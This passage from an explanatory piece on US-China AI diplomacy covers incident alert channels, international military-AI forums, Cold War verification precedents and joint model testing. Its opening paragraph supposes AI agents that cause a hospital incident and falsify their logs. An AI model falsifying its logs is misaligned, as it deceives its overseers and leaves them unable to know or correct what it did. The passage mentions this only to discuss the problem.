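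If something similar had hit a Chinese hospital, Beijing would have wanted to know whether it was an attack. An American assurance that it was an accident would carry little weight on its own, because an attacker could say the same thing. The assurance would be more credible if it arrived before the Chinese had noticed anything and told them how to stop the agents, since a deliberate attacker would be undermining its attack by doing so. The message would also have to reveal something about the agents, and if the agents had falsified their logs, the Americans might not know the full story.

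Rapid alerts between governments require preparation. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted by VOA, said the United States and China would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and then a shared threshold for telling the other side. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. An investor quoted in The Straits Times asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident.

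It is also uncertain whether the channel would cover military mistakes, such as the false intelligence report that nearly led American troops to board a Chinese ship in 2026. Economic officials might not know about such a case, and defence officials might refuse to discuss it.

### Wider forums

Other governments have tried to set common standards. At a summit in The Hague in February 2023, China joined the United States and dozens of other countries in endorsing a call for responsible military AI. The United States also endorsed the more detailed "blueprint" that followed in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, neither signed the final text, and only 35 of the 85 countries present did.

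In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain by a large majority, with Russia voting against. In it, the Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. Governments can use their submissions to explain how they interpret the law of war without revealing what their systems can do. The process also lets diplomats from smaller countries raise the subject, which they have few other places to do.

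### Do talks improve estimates of strength?

There is a strong case that these channels prevent accidents but do not improve estimates of capability. A country can use a hotline to explain why its ship turned, and the rules for encounters set how close a pilot may fly. An American analyst could read every document from 2026 without learning anything more about how accurately Chinese software finds a tank.

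Channels can also fail when leaders need them. Beijing suspended several military contacts in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The two governments agreed that November to restore contact, but UA.News reports that they have made limited use of the channels since.

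The case for regular contact is that people learn from it over several years. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, expects little from formal AI agreements but thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. Unofficial meetings can go into more detail. According to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), more than 30 participants met in Dubai in November 2025 to work through specific cases and compare what each side means by "loss of control". They found that they were using the same words differently, and neither side had to disclose a weapon to learn this.

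During the Cold War, contact between the rivals sometimes corrected estimates of military strength. In September 1987 the Soviet Union let American congressmen visit a huge unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk, which some officials in Washington feared was meant to direct a nationwide missile defence. The visitors took hundreds of photographs, found the construction poor, and thought the radar badly suited to this purpose. They also judged that it did not yet violate the treaty limiting missile defences, but two years later Moscow admitted that it did.

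A 1988 exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better model for AI because it improved how both sides measured the size of nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Some American seismologists replied that the rock under the Soviet test site carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so Soviet explosions looked larger from a distance than they were. In August and September 1988, each country let the other's scientists place instruments close to a nuclear test and compare the true yield with the distant readings. The results helped settle the dispute without either side having to show how its bombs worked.

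American and Chinese testers could each test an open-weight model that both already have, for example on its skill at finding software flaws, and then compare scores. If the American test gave 60% and the Chinese one 80%, each side would know that the other's published figures needed adjusting. Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing could include such a trial, though the officials would have to leave out their most sensitive test questions.

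More accurate scores would not always make the two countries safer, because close rivals that learn they are evenly matched may take more risks to get ahead. The trial would make the public evidence easier to interpret, but it would not reveal a secret military model, so each government would still have to guess how much its rival was holding back.
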